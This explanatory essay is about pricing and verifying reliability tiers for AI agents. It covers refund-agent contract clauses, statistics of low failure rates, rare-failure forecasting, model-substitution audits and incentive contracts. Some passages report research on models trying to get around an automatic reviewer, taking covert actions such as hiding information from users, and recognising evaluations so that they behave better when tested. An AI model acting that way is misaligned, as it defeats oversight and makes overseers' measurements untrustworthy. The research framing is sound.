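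If a shop edits its AI agent's instructions every week and each edit suspends the guarantee until someone retests the agent, the guarantee will rarely be in force. If edits don't suspend it, the provider is guaranteeing the effects of instructions it has never seen. A workable contract would probably let the deployer make certain changes freely, such as updating opening hours, and require a retest for the rest.

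### A sample clause

A guarantee for an agent that handles a shop's refunds might read as follows.

> 1. In each calendar month, the Agent will make an Unauthorised Refund in no more than 0.1% of Covered Tasks and a Wrongful Refusal in no more than 2%.
> 2. An Unauthorised Refund is one that exceeds what the customer paid, goes to someone other than the payer, or breaks the Refund Policy, judged on the order record at the time.
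> 3. A Wrongful Refusal is a refusal of a refund that the Refund Policy requires, judged on the same record.
> 4. A Covered Task is one customer's request, in English, for a refund of up to $500 on one order, while the Agent runs Model Version 4.1 with Instruction Set 7 and the permissions in Schedule B.
> 5. The Provider will log every request, order record, tool call and outcome. A Covered Task without a complete log counts as an Unauthorised Refund.
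> 6. The promise excludes failures caused by errors in the Deployer's data, faults in the payment system or deliberate manipulation by a customer.
> 7. For each Unauthorised Refund above the limit, the Provider will pay the average value of that month's Unauthorised Refunds. For each Wrongful Refusal above the limit, it will credit $10.

With 20,000 covered tasks in a month, the clause permits 20 unauthorised refunds. If the agent makes 50, averaging $80, the provider owes $80 for each of the 30 above the limit, or $2,400.

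The parties could still argue about much of this. Suppose the refund policy covers items that arrive damaged, and the AI refunds a customer who sent a blurred photo of a scratched kettle. The deployer says the refund broke the policy because the photo doesn't prove the damage. The provider says the policy doesn't specify how clear a photo has to be.

Or suppose the payment system pays a refund but times out before confirming it, so the agent tries again and the customer receives the money twice. The provider blames the payment system, which point 6 excludes. The deployer replies that the agent should have checked before trying again.

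The exclusion for manipulation is even more contentious. If a customer pretends to be a manager and gets the agent to approve a refund, the provider owes nothing under point 6, but the deployer may feel that it paid in large part for an agent that resists such tricks. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent accepts a false claim of authority without checking, so a provider that does well under this clause could still do badly on their test.

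Under Point 4, either side can end the guarantee, perhaps by accident. If the deployer adds a line asking the agent to be generous to loyal customers, the agent is no longer running on Instruction Set 7 and the guarantee ends. If the provider retires Version 4.1, the guarantee lapses when the deployer most needs to know how the replacement behaves. The deployer should ask for notice before a version is retired, and for the guarantee to carry over to the next one.

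The clause also misses some failures. Suppose a customer asks how long the shop accepts returns, and the agent wrongly replies that the deadline has passed. The customer gives up without requesting a refund, so the shop keeps the customer's $80. The month's figures show no failure because there was no covered task.

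## How could anyone check a promised failure rate?

A buyer can check a modest promise, such as one failure in 1,000 tasks, with a few thousand well-graded tests. Checking a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. At very low rates, the grader (the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure) may make more mistakes than the agent. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer tests, but most of these methods require access to the model that only the provider has.

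### What a clean test proves

Suppose a provider promises a shop that its agent will make an unauthorised refund in at most one task in 1,000. The shop runs 1,000 test requests and sees no failures. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that failed twice as often as promised would still show no failures in about 14% of such tests.

If each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The shop wants an agent that breaks the promise to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it solves

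$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$. After $n$ tests without a failure, the shop can therefore rule out failure rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of $n$ tests, not that the promise has a 95% chance of being true.

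| Promised failure rate | Tests needed if none fails | If exactly one fails | If exactly two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and the shop needs some 1,700 more tests without a failure to bring it back down. The parties should agree on such extensions in advance. If the provider could extend the test whenever it liked, an agent that fails more often than promised would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

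Requiring a test with no failures also makes it hard for honest providers to pass. An agent that fails at half the promised rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than promised. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer but costs more.

Catching a broken promise is much easier than confirming a kept one. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000 tasks, four or more failures in 1,000 tasks would happen only about 2% of the time, so a shop that sees four has good grounds to complain. But a shop with 200 refund requests a month would need 15 months to collect 3,000 results without a failure, and 125 years to collect 300,000.

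These numbers are for setting an upper limit on the failure rate. Measuring the rate itself takes more runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million runs.

Published safety tests often report only that the failure rate was zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples. It also cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues that found no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs of a specially trained model. By the $3/n$ rule, that result only rules out rates above about 1 in 930.

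### When the grader makes more mistakes than the agent

The rule assumes that the grader is always right. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the grader flags about 50 good ones and one real failure. The measured rate is 0.51%, 51 times the true rate. This grader would also flag about 15 outputs from a flawless agent in a 3,000-task test.

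The parties could subtract the false alarms if they knew the exact false-alarm rate. But someone would have to check about 2 million good outputs by hand to measure that rate with a standard error of half the agent's failure rate. Having a person recheck the 51 flagged outputs would take far less work.

A second look doesn't find the failures that the grader missed, though. If the grader misses half of all failures, the agent's true failure rate is twice the measured rate, and a person would have to read about 20,000 unflagged outputs to find one missed failure. A program can detect some failures, such as a refund larger than the purchase, by comparing two numbers, and it will almost never be wrong. This is another reason to limit strict guarantees to actions that leave a clear record.

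### The limit that safety engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem when aircraft began to depend on software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study by Butler and Finelli, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

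Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. The rarest bugs take the longest to find, so each improvement takes more testing than the last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

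A provider also can't safely calculate a low failure rate by multiplying the rates of an agent and a second AI that checks its work, because the two may fail together. If the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and the checker misses one failure in 100, multiplying gives one undetected failure in 100,000 tasks. Butler and Finelli reject a similar argument for backup programs because nobody can show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

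AI tiers would be much less demanding than aviation standards, and agents can be tested more quickly than flight software. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the aviation standard. A provider can likewise run thousands of copies of a refund agent on recorded requests. But Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it, and this is probably the bigger obstacle for an AI agent.

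In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. That distance is three divided by the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Waymo has now driven about that far. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Injuries are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are too rare, since human drivers would cause only about three. The evidence also covers many versions of the software, and Waymo could collect it only by putting its cars on public roads before it knew the result.

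### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. Their method uses the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one, and those chances carry information even if no test fails. The method has four steps:

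1. For each of several hundred test queries, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. The team mostly calculated this from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a roughly straight line, so fit one.
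4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$. This predicts the score of the riskiest query among $n$ in real use, which converts back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has dropped by a third, from six to four. A straight line means the number drops by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

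The team tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their less-trained base versions. When it used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The team's forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given level of risk, which is closer to a failure rate, were typically off by a factor of six or seven.

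A forecast like this is accurate enough to warn a developer about a danger. But it could easily be too imprecise to distinguish a tier that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in 10,000, because those rates differ by only a factor of ten.

The forecast also assumes that the test includes the kinds of queries that later cause the most trouble. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 with 250 test prompts and 2,050 later ones.

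They trace the errors to three causes: random noise, because the line depends on a handful of queries; tails that curve instead of following a straight line; and dangerous kinds of input that are missing from the test. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

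No forecaster can predict a danger that leaves no trace in the test, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They fine-tune it until forecasts from small samples match its results on larger ones. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They also warn that training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

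### One model, three failure rates

A measured failure rate depends heavily on what the grader counts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts about safety and security 100 times each on two small models. On a conventional test with three attempts per prompt, the models looked nearly identical, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. The table shows the failures per 100,000 queries that Broadwater's longer test implies.

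| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate relative to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 times |
| Also an answer that doesn't clearly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 times |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 times |

GPT-OSS would meet a promised failure rate of 2% under the first two definitions but far exceed it under the third. Gemma has a higher failure rate under all three, but a buyer deciding how much extra to pay for GPT-OSS would reach a very different answer under each definition.

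The AI model GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and Broadwater checked 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 grades were right, the grader's error rate could still be up to 3% under the $3/n$ rule, more than twice the rate of harmful answers from GPT-OSS. Repeating a prompt also reveals little about prompts that aren't in the test. If one kind of request makes up 1% of a deployer's traffic, a random sample of 90 prompts has about a 40% chance of missing it.

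*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests setting a separate "failure budget" for each use, with a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts three times as much as a medium one and six times as much as a minor one. This avoids treating every failure alike, but the grader must also judge severity correctly.

### Getting by with fewer tests

Repeated sampling can find failures that a single pass misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

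Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid so many attempts. They alter the model's internal signals so that it misbehaves more often, collect the failures, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and gave similar estimates.

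Reichherzer and colleagues make failures more common by reversing the effect of a model's safety training. They measure the altered model's failure rate and use it to estimate the original model's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing. With about 1,000 graded runs, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

These methods can miss failures that the alteration doesn't make more common. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, imagines a model that sometimes insults people. If the altered model says "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon", the estimate could leave out most of the insults. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem with longer pieces of code, which can go wrong in several ways.

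A buyer usually can't use these methods on a closed model. Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full word probabilities from the model before and after its safety training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) requires only the original model, but its method uses the model's internal signals to find half-finished answers likely to go wrong. The provider would have to run such tests itself or give an auditor access.

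Kim and colleagues estimate failure rates without looking inside the model. They generated about 100,000 versions of simple maths problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one problem, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They tested the troublesome values more often and corrected the estimate for this, which let them use up to 156 times fewer runs. A shop could do something similar by varying the price, item and reason in a refund request, as long as it knew the right decision for each version.

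Because the failures cluster, two customers can also get very different failure rates from the same model. A customer who never uses 2/7 would see few of those failures, while one who uses it in every calculation would see a failure rate far above the advertised one.

### When real use differs from the test

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles the work. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's rate from another's. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request to a language model could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Deployers should therefore test an agent on their own past requests instead of relying on the provider's benchmark, and test it again when they add products or enter a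 new country.

Hostile users create a different problem because they search for failures. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once if someone tries it 10,000 times. An attacker who finds a reliable trick can also repeat it. In a shop that handles 20,000 tasks a month, ordinary customers might cause only two failures, while one person could use such a trick to get 50 refunds. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is almost no help in predicting failures from attacks. The shop would need a separate test in which skilled attackers try to cause failures with a fixed amount of time and money.

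The count of tasks has to start again after each update. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't. If the provider changes the model every month, a shop with 20,000 tasks a month can never show from its own records that any version fails less often than about once in 6,700 tasks. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the shop may combine results from two versions and get a rate that describes neither.

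An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being tested made models take fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users.

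Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. If an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 tasks, its measured failure rate will be 1 in 10,000 no matter how many tests it takes. A deployer could hide test requests among real ones, but testing an agent that makes payments would require moving real money or building a fake payment system realistic enough to fool it.

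### Counting failures in use

Monitoring an agent at work avoids many of these problems, because the tasks, customers and model version are the real ones. It also makes the promise simpler to check. For example, the sample refund clause allows 20 unauthorised refunds in a month with 20,000 tasks, so the parties only have to count the unauthorised refunds.

Chance still affects the count, so an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would exceed the limit in about 44% of months. To reduce that to 5% of months, the provider would need an agent with a true rate of about 0.07%.

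Failures may also come in clumps, which makes a bad month harder to interpret. In the Californian self-driving data that Pan and colleagues analysed, the variance in monthly exits from autonomous mode was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo, and about three times for Pony AI. After the correction for clumping, an apparent improvement in Waymo's record could no longer be distinguished from chance.

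With monitoring, the harm may happen before anyone counts it. Pan and colleagues recommend a separate checkpoint that examines an agent's actions before they take effect and that the agent can't switch off. Its records would also give earlier warning of a change, because if the checkpoint stops 19 of every 20 unauthorised refunds, blocked attempts are 19 times as common as completed ones. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries as another early warning.

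Checking a promised failure rate depends on who holds the logs. The provider usually has the model's inputs and outputs, while the deployer has the order records and hears from customers when something goes wrong. The provider benefits if failures go unrecorded, and a deployer that is owed money for each failure benefits if ordinary mistakes count as failures. Both could keep copies of the logs and let an independent auditor, perhaps one working for an insurer, grade a random sample. The auditor would need to draw the sample from all tasks, not just those that led to complaints.

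Small deployers would have to pool their records to check the stricter tiers. A hundred shops that each run 20,000 tasks a month would together produce 2 million, enough to check a promise of 1 failure in 100,000 even if the model changed every month. The provider is often the only company that could combine those logs, and it has the most to lose from a bad result. Even if the provider reported the pooled rate honestly, that rate could hide a higher one at a shop whose customers make unusually difficult requests.

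## How can a buyer be sure of getting the tier paid for?

A buyer can't be completely sure. Cheap tests can catch a reseller that replaces an expensive model with a very different one, but they are much less reliable when the reseller swaps the model for only some requests. A buyer could instead pay in a way that makes swapping unprofitable, but most buyers lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

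### Why a provider might swap models

Model substitution means secretly serving a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. OpenAI charges 100 times as much per input token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna, so a reseller that billed for Astra and served Luna could keep almost the whole input charge. Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the consequences and can't see the difference. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The AI provider could send some notes to a cheaper model and blame any bad summary on the ordinary randomness of language models.

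A single bad output doesn't prove that the provider used a worse model, because even the better model sometimes fails. Suppose a shop pays for a tier that fails on 0.1% of tasks, and the provider sends 5% of the shop's tasks to a model that fails on 1%. In a month with 20,000 tasks, expected failures rise from 20 to 29. An honest provider would have 29 or more failures in about 3% of months, so a shop that counted 29 would have reason to suspect the provider but couldn't be sure.

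The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three "shadow APIs", which sell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't. The researchers checked eight models at each reseller with a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed. When the researchers ran the test on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly failed honest services 3% of the time and passed dishonest ones 5% of the time.

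A model can pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse through a reseller. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of two resellers, yet the test identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The team doesn't establish why the resellers' scores were lower.

### What outputs can reveal

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main ways to detect a swap. The hardest swap to detect was to a quantised model, a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely and costs less to run.

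| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | About 50% accurate at telling a model from its quantised version, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | A hidden instruction to give another name usually works |
| Compare many outputs statistically with the real model's | No better than chance when only 20% of outputs came from the quantised version |
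| Run a benchmark | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one test and its quantised version 77.8% |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives to each word | Needs a copy of the real model, and many providers reveal few or no probabilities |

A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. An exact comparison of outputs is not reliable either. Even with randomness turned off, the outputs of commercial services never fully matched those of the same models on the team's own machines, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

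Newer audits are much better at detecting complete swaps. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions near the limits of their knowledge, where they differ in what they can recall. Across 16 services, it caught all 155 swaps that would have saved the seller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services.

Partial swaps are harder to detect because honest sellers also change settings that affect the output. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on the fact that a changed setting shifts all the replies, while an occasional substitute produces a few that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. There has also been some progress in detecting quantised models. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) scored 1.00 at distinguishing two precisions of one Qwen model, but only 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. Different companies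 ran the two versions, so their other settings may account for some of the difference.

These audits compare a service with a trustworthy reference, usually the developer's own service. They can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer of a closed model, because nobody else has a copy to compare with. A customer who buys directly from the developer could compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, but an honest update would also change the answers.

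### Comparing a service with itself

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an audit of reasoning effort that needs no reference. Reasoning effort is a setting that makes a model think for longer and usually raises the bill, so it already works somewhat like a tier. The auditor sends many puzzles of the same kind, each once at the effort the customer paid for and once at low effort, in random order. If the seller secretly runs both requests at low effort, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid answer would win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. The auditor continues until the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of certifying a cheat below 5%.

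The method worked on 20 of 27 models, and each certification cost between $0.001 and $3.70. It failed on GPT-6 Astra, whose low setting did as well as its high one on the puzzles, and an audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. Six of the seven commercial resellers audited failed on at least one model. In 9 of the 20 failed audits, the seller appeared to deliver too little reasoning. In the other 11, it delivered more than the customer asked for, which raises the bill for customers who pay by the token.

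A similar test could compare failure-rate tiers. By the paper's formula, a shop would need to send about 700 tasks to both a 0.1% tier and a 1% tier to show that the first was better, assuming that failures are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. That is far fewer than the 3,000 failure-free tests needed to confirm the 0.1% rate. But the more expensive tier could do better in this comparison and still fail more often than promised.

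### Proving which model ran

To earn buyers' trust, a provider could supply evidence with each answer. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust option. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a chip that runs the model in an encrypted area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter, and signs a record of the software loaded at launch. The buyer could check that record against a published fingerprint of the promised model.

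Secure hardware slows a model only slightly. In Cai and colleagues' test with an 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model. The bigger obstacles are that the provider has to offer the service and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

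With a cryptographic proof, the buyer wouldn't need to trust the manufacturer. According to *Sable* (2026), anyone could check such a proof at any later time without seeing the model's weights. But ordinary models can give slightly different results depending on how the server groups requests, so the provider would have to convert the model to a version that always calculates in exactly the same way. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers. Even so, a proof for a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 16 tokens of context took 99 seconds. The proof also can't show that the converted model behaves like the original.

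Either kind of evidence would show which model ran but not how often it fails. The evidence would be most useful if each tier were just a named model that someone had already tested. If the expensive tier also included a second AI that checked every payment, the evidence would have to cover the checker too.

### Paying for performance

Saig and colleagues instead have the buyer grade each output and pay more for good ones. A provider that uses the cheap model then loses more in payments than it saves in costs, so the buyer doesn't need to know which model ran.

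Suppose the promised model costs the provider $c_H$ per task and succeeds with probability $p$, while the cheap one costs $c_L$ and succeeds with probability $q$. The buyer pays $B$ for a success and nothing for a failure. The provider has no reason to cheat if

$$pB-c_H\ge qB-c_L,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad B\ge\frac{c_H-c_L}{p-q}.$$

The required payment rises as the gap between the two success rates narrows, regardless of how hard the task is. In the team's calculations for a family of coding models, the easier of two sets of programming problems required higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. These payments can be large because the buyer can withhold them but can't fine the provider.

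The buyer usually doesn't know the provider's costs, but an upper limit on the cost difference is enough to set the payments. Allowing for this uncertainty raised payments by about 15% in the coding examples. For conversations that another AI scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a bonus for the highest and a standard fee for the rest. The team warns that benchmarks don't capture the variety of real requests, so a buyer who copied these figures could easily set the payments wrong.

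### When to pay for a closer look

Grading is often expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the buyer look at a cheap signal first and then decide whether to pay for a proper inspection.

In one example, the cheap signal is the answer's length. The buyer accepts answers longer than 250 characters without inspection and pays $0.03 for each. A person compares each of the other answers with one from an older model, GPT-4, and the buyer pays $0.47 if the new answer is better. If a better answer is worth $2 to the buyer, this contract leaves the buyer with about $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than the best contract without selective inspection. It also gives the provider a reason to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models available.

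When a buyer should inspect depends on the price of inspection. In a software repair example, the buyer runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. If the extra tests are cheap, the buyer should run them if both initial tests pass. If they are more expensive, the buyer should run them only if both initial tests fail, and above a still higher price the buyer should not run them at all.

Inspection can also use up everything the buyer would gain. Suppose good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the provider $1, and the buyer can recognise it only through a $1 inspection. After paying for both, the buyer gains nothing. Random spot checks reduce the cost, and in theory a buyer could inspect very rarely by promising an enormous payment whenever an inspected answer turns out to be good. No real buyer could fund that promise, so the team also studies contracts in which an inspection can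 only lower the payment.

### When the customer can leave at any time

These contracts are designed for deals whose length both sides know, but most AI customers can leave whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* shows how this can undo the incentive to be honest. Its example uses results from a software repair benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks at $27.03 each and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50% at $8.05.

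Suppose the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider gets one payment whichever model it uses. Opus needs 1.64 attempts on average, costing $44.31, and Sonnet needs two, costing $16.10. Sonnet is therefore $28.21 more profitable, and a higher payment wouldn't give the provider a reason to use Opus because it would raise the profit from both models equally.

An extra failed attempt may not matter much to a customer who only wants one bug fixed, but it matters a lot if each failure is an unauthorised refund. A model that fails 0.1% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time both almost always succeed at the first attempt, so a provider that expected the customer to leave after one success would prefer the less reliable model if it cost even 1% less.

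If the customer pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, because the record always ends with a failure. The provider would lose $69.31 on average with Opus and $16.10 with Sonnet, so it would again choose Sonnet.

The paper's solution is to judge the whole record at whatever point the customer leaves. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the buyer calculates the likelihood ratio

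$$M=\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{f},$$

which is the probability of that record with the cheap model divided by its probability with the promised one. The theorem says that the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum if $M\le 1$, meaning that the evidence doesn't favour the cheap model, and nothing otherwise. In the example, each success multiplies $M$ by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28, so the provider gets paid if at least about 56% of the tasks succeeded.

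To find the fixed sum, the buyer considers every rule the customer might use for leaving. For each rule, the buyer divides the extra cost of the promised model by the statistical distance between the records the two models would produce. The largest result is the sum required. For one task, the distance is just the gap between the success rates, so the payment is

$$\frac{27.03-8.05}{0.61-0.50}\approx \$173.$$

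With Opus, the provider would earn this payment 61% of the time, or about $105 on average for work that costs $27. Its expected profit would be about $78 with either model, just enough to remove the reason to cheat. An honest provider would still go unpaid on 39% of tasks.

### Why pooling helps

Under the same formula, failure-rate tiers require payments far larger than the cost difference between the models. If the promised model fails on 0.1% of tasks and the cheap one on 1%, their success rates differ by only 0.009, so the payment for each success must be about 111 times the difference in cost per task. If the better model costs one cent more per task, the buyer has to offer $1.11 per success. The payment must be this large because a provider that substitutes the cheap model loses it on only an additional 0.9% of tasks.

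Pooling tasks solves most of this problem, because the two models' records differ much more over many tasks than over one. In the paper's setup, a single step can be a month's work. The table applies the theorem to one batch, where the customer can leave only at the end.

| Tasks in the batch | Most failures the buyer will pay for | Payment per task, relative to the cost difference | Chance that an honest provider goes unpaid |
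|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 111 times | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 11.7 times | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.9 times | 10% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5 times | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.03 times | 2% |

For 1,000 tasks and a cost difference of one cent per task, the buyer would offer to pay about $10.30 if no more than three tasks failed. A flat fee on top could cover the provider's other costs without affecting its choice of model.

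This calculation assumes the provider uses one model for the whole batch. If it sent only 50 of the 1,000 tasks to the cheap model, it would save 50 cents and lose about 42 cents in expected payment, so cheating would still be profitable. The buyer would have to offer about $18 to remove the gain from small swaps like this.

The theorem also compares only two ways of choosing models, although a contract based on it can deter others. In a test with Claude models, one such contract made the promised model more profitable than every alternative on the leaderboard. But according to the paper, a contract designed to deter the use of one cheap model might not deter the use of another that is less accurate and more expensive.

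Buyers who don't know the cheap model's success rate can use a running score instead. The score starts at 1, rises after results below the promised level and falls after results above it. With the best settings for the two tiers above, a clean task multiplies the score by 0.991 and a failure multiplies it by 10, so about 254 clean tasks offset one failure. With other settings, the buyer has to offer more.

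The paper lists several other limits. Its contracts guard against the worst possible rule for leaving, which real customers may never use. Longer deals allow a wider range of such rules, which raises the price. The paper also leaves out competition and other market forces. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the terms, or can join with others who do.

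### What small customers can do

The statistics are less of an obstacle for small customers than they might seem. A shop with 200 tasks a month would need to offer a conditional payment of only about 1.5 times the cost difference per task, and it wouldn't have to confirm the failure rate first. But an honest provider would lose that payment in 18% of months, so it would probably want a higher price. The shop would also have to pay for grading, and the provider could refuse to negotiate.

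Small customers might still benefit if providers offered performance pricing as a standard option, which Saig and colleagues suggest they could do to become more competitive. In the meantime, customers can run cheap audits on resellers or buy directly from the developer. An audit may be of little use against an unofficial reseller, since anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified. Four of the 17 have already closed, leaving their customers nobody to ask for a refund.

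Small shops would have more bargaining power if they joined together, but this wouldn't protect each of them equally. Twenty shops with 50 tasks each could together negotiate the 1,000-task contract in the table. But if the group offered only the minimum payment, the provider could still profit by giving one shop the cheap model for every task.

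## What would set the price of each tier?

A tier's price would fall between what the provider pays to reach the promised failure rate and what the buyer would lose without it. Strong competition should push the price towards the provider's cost. With weak competition, the provider can charge closer to the buyer's loss and may even profit from making the cheap tier worse than it needs to be.

### What it costs to prevent a failure

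A provider has roughly six ways to lower an agent's failure rate.

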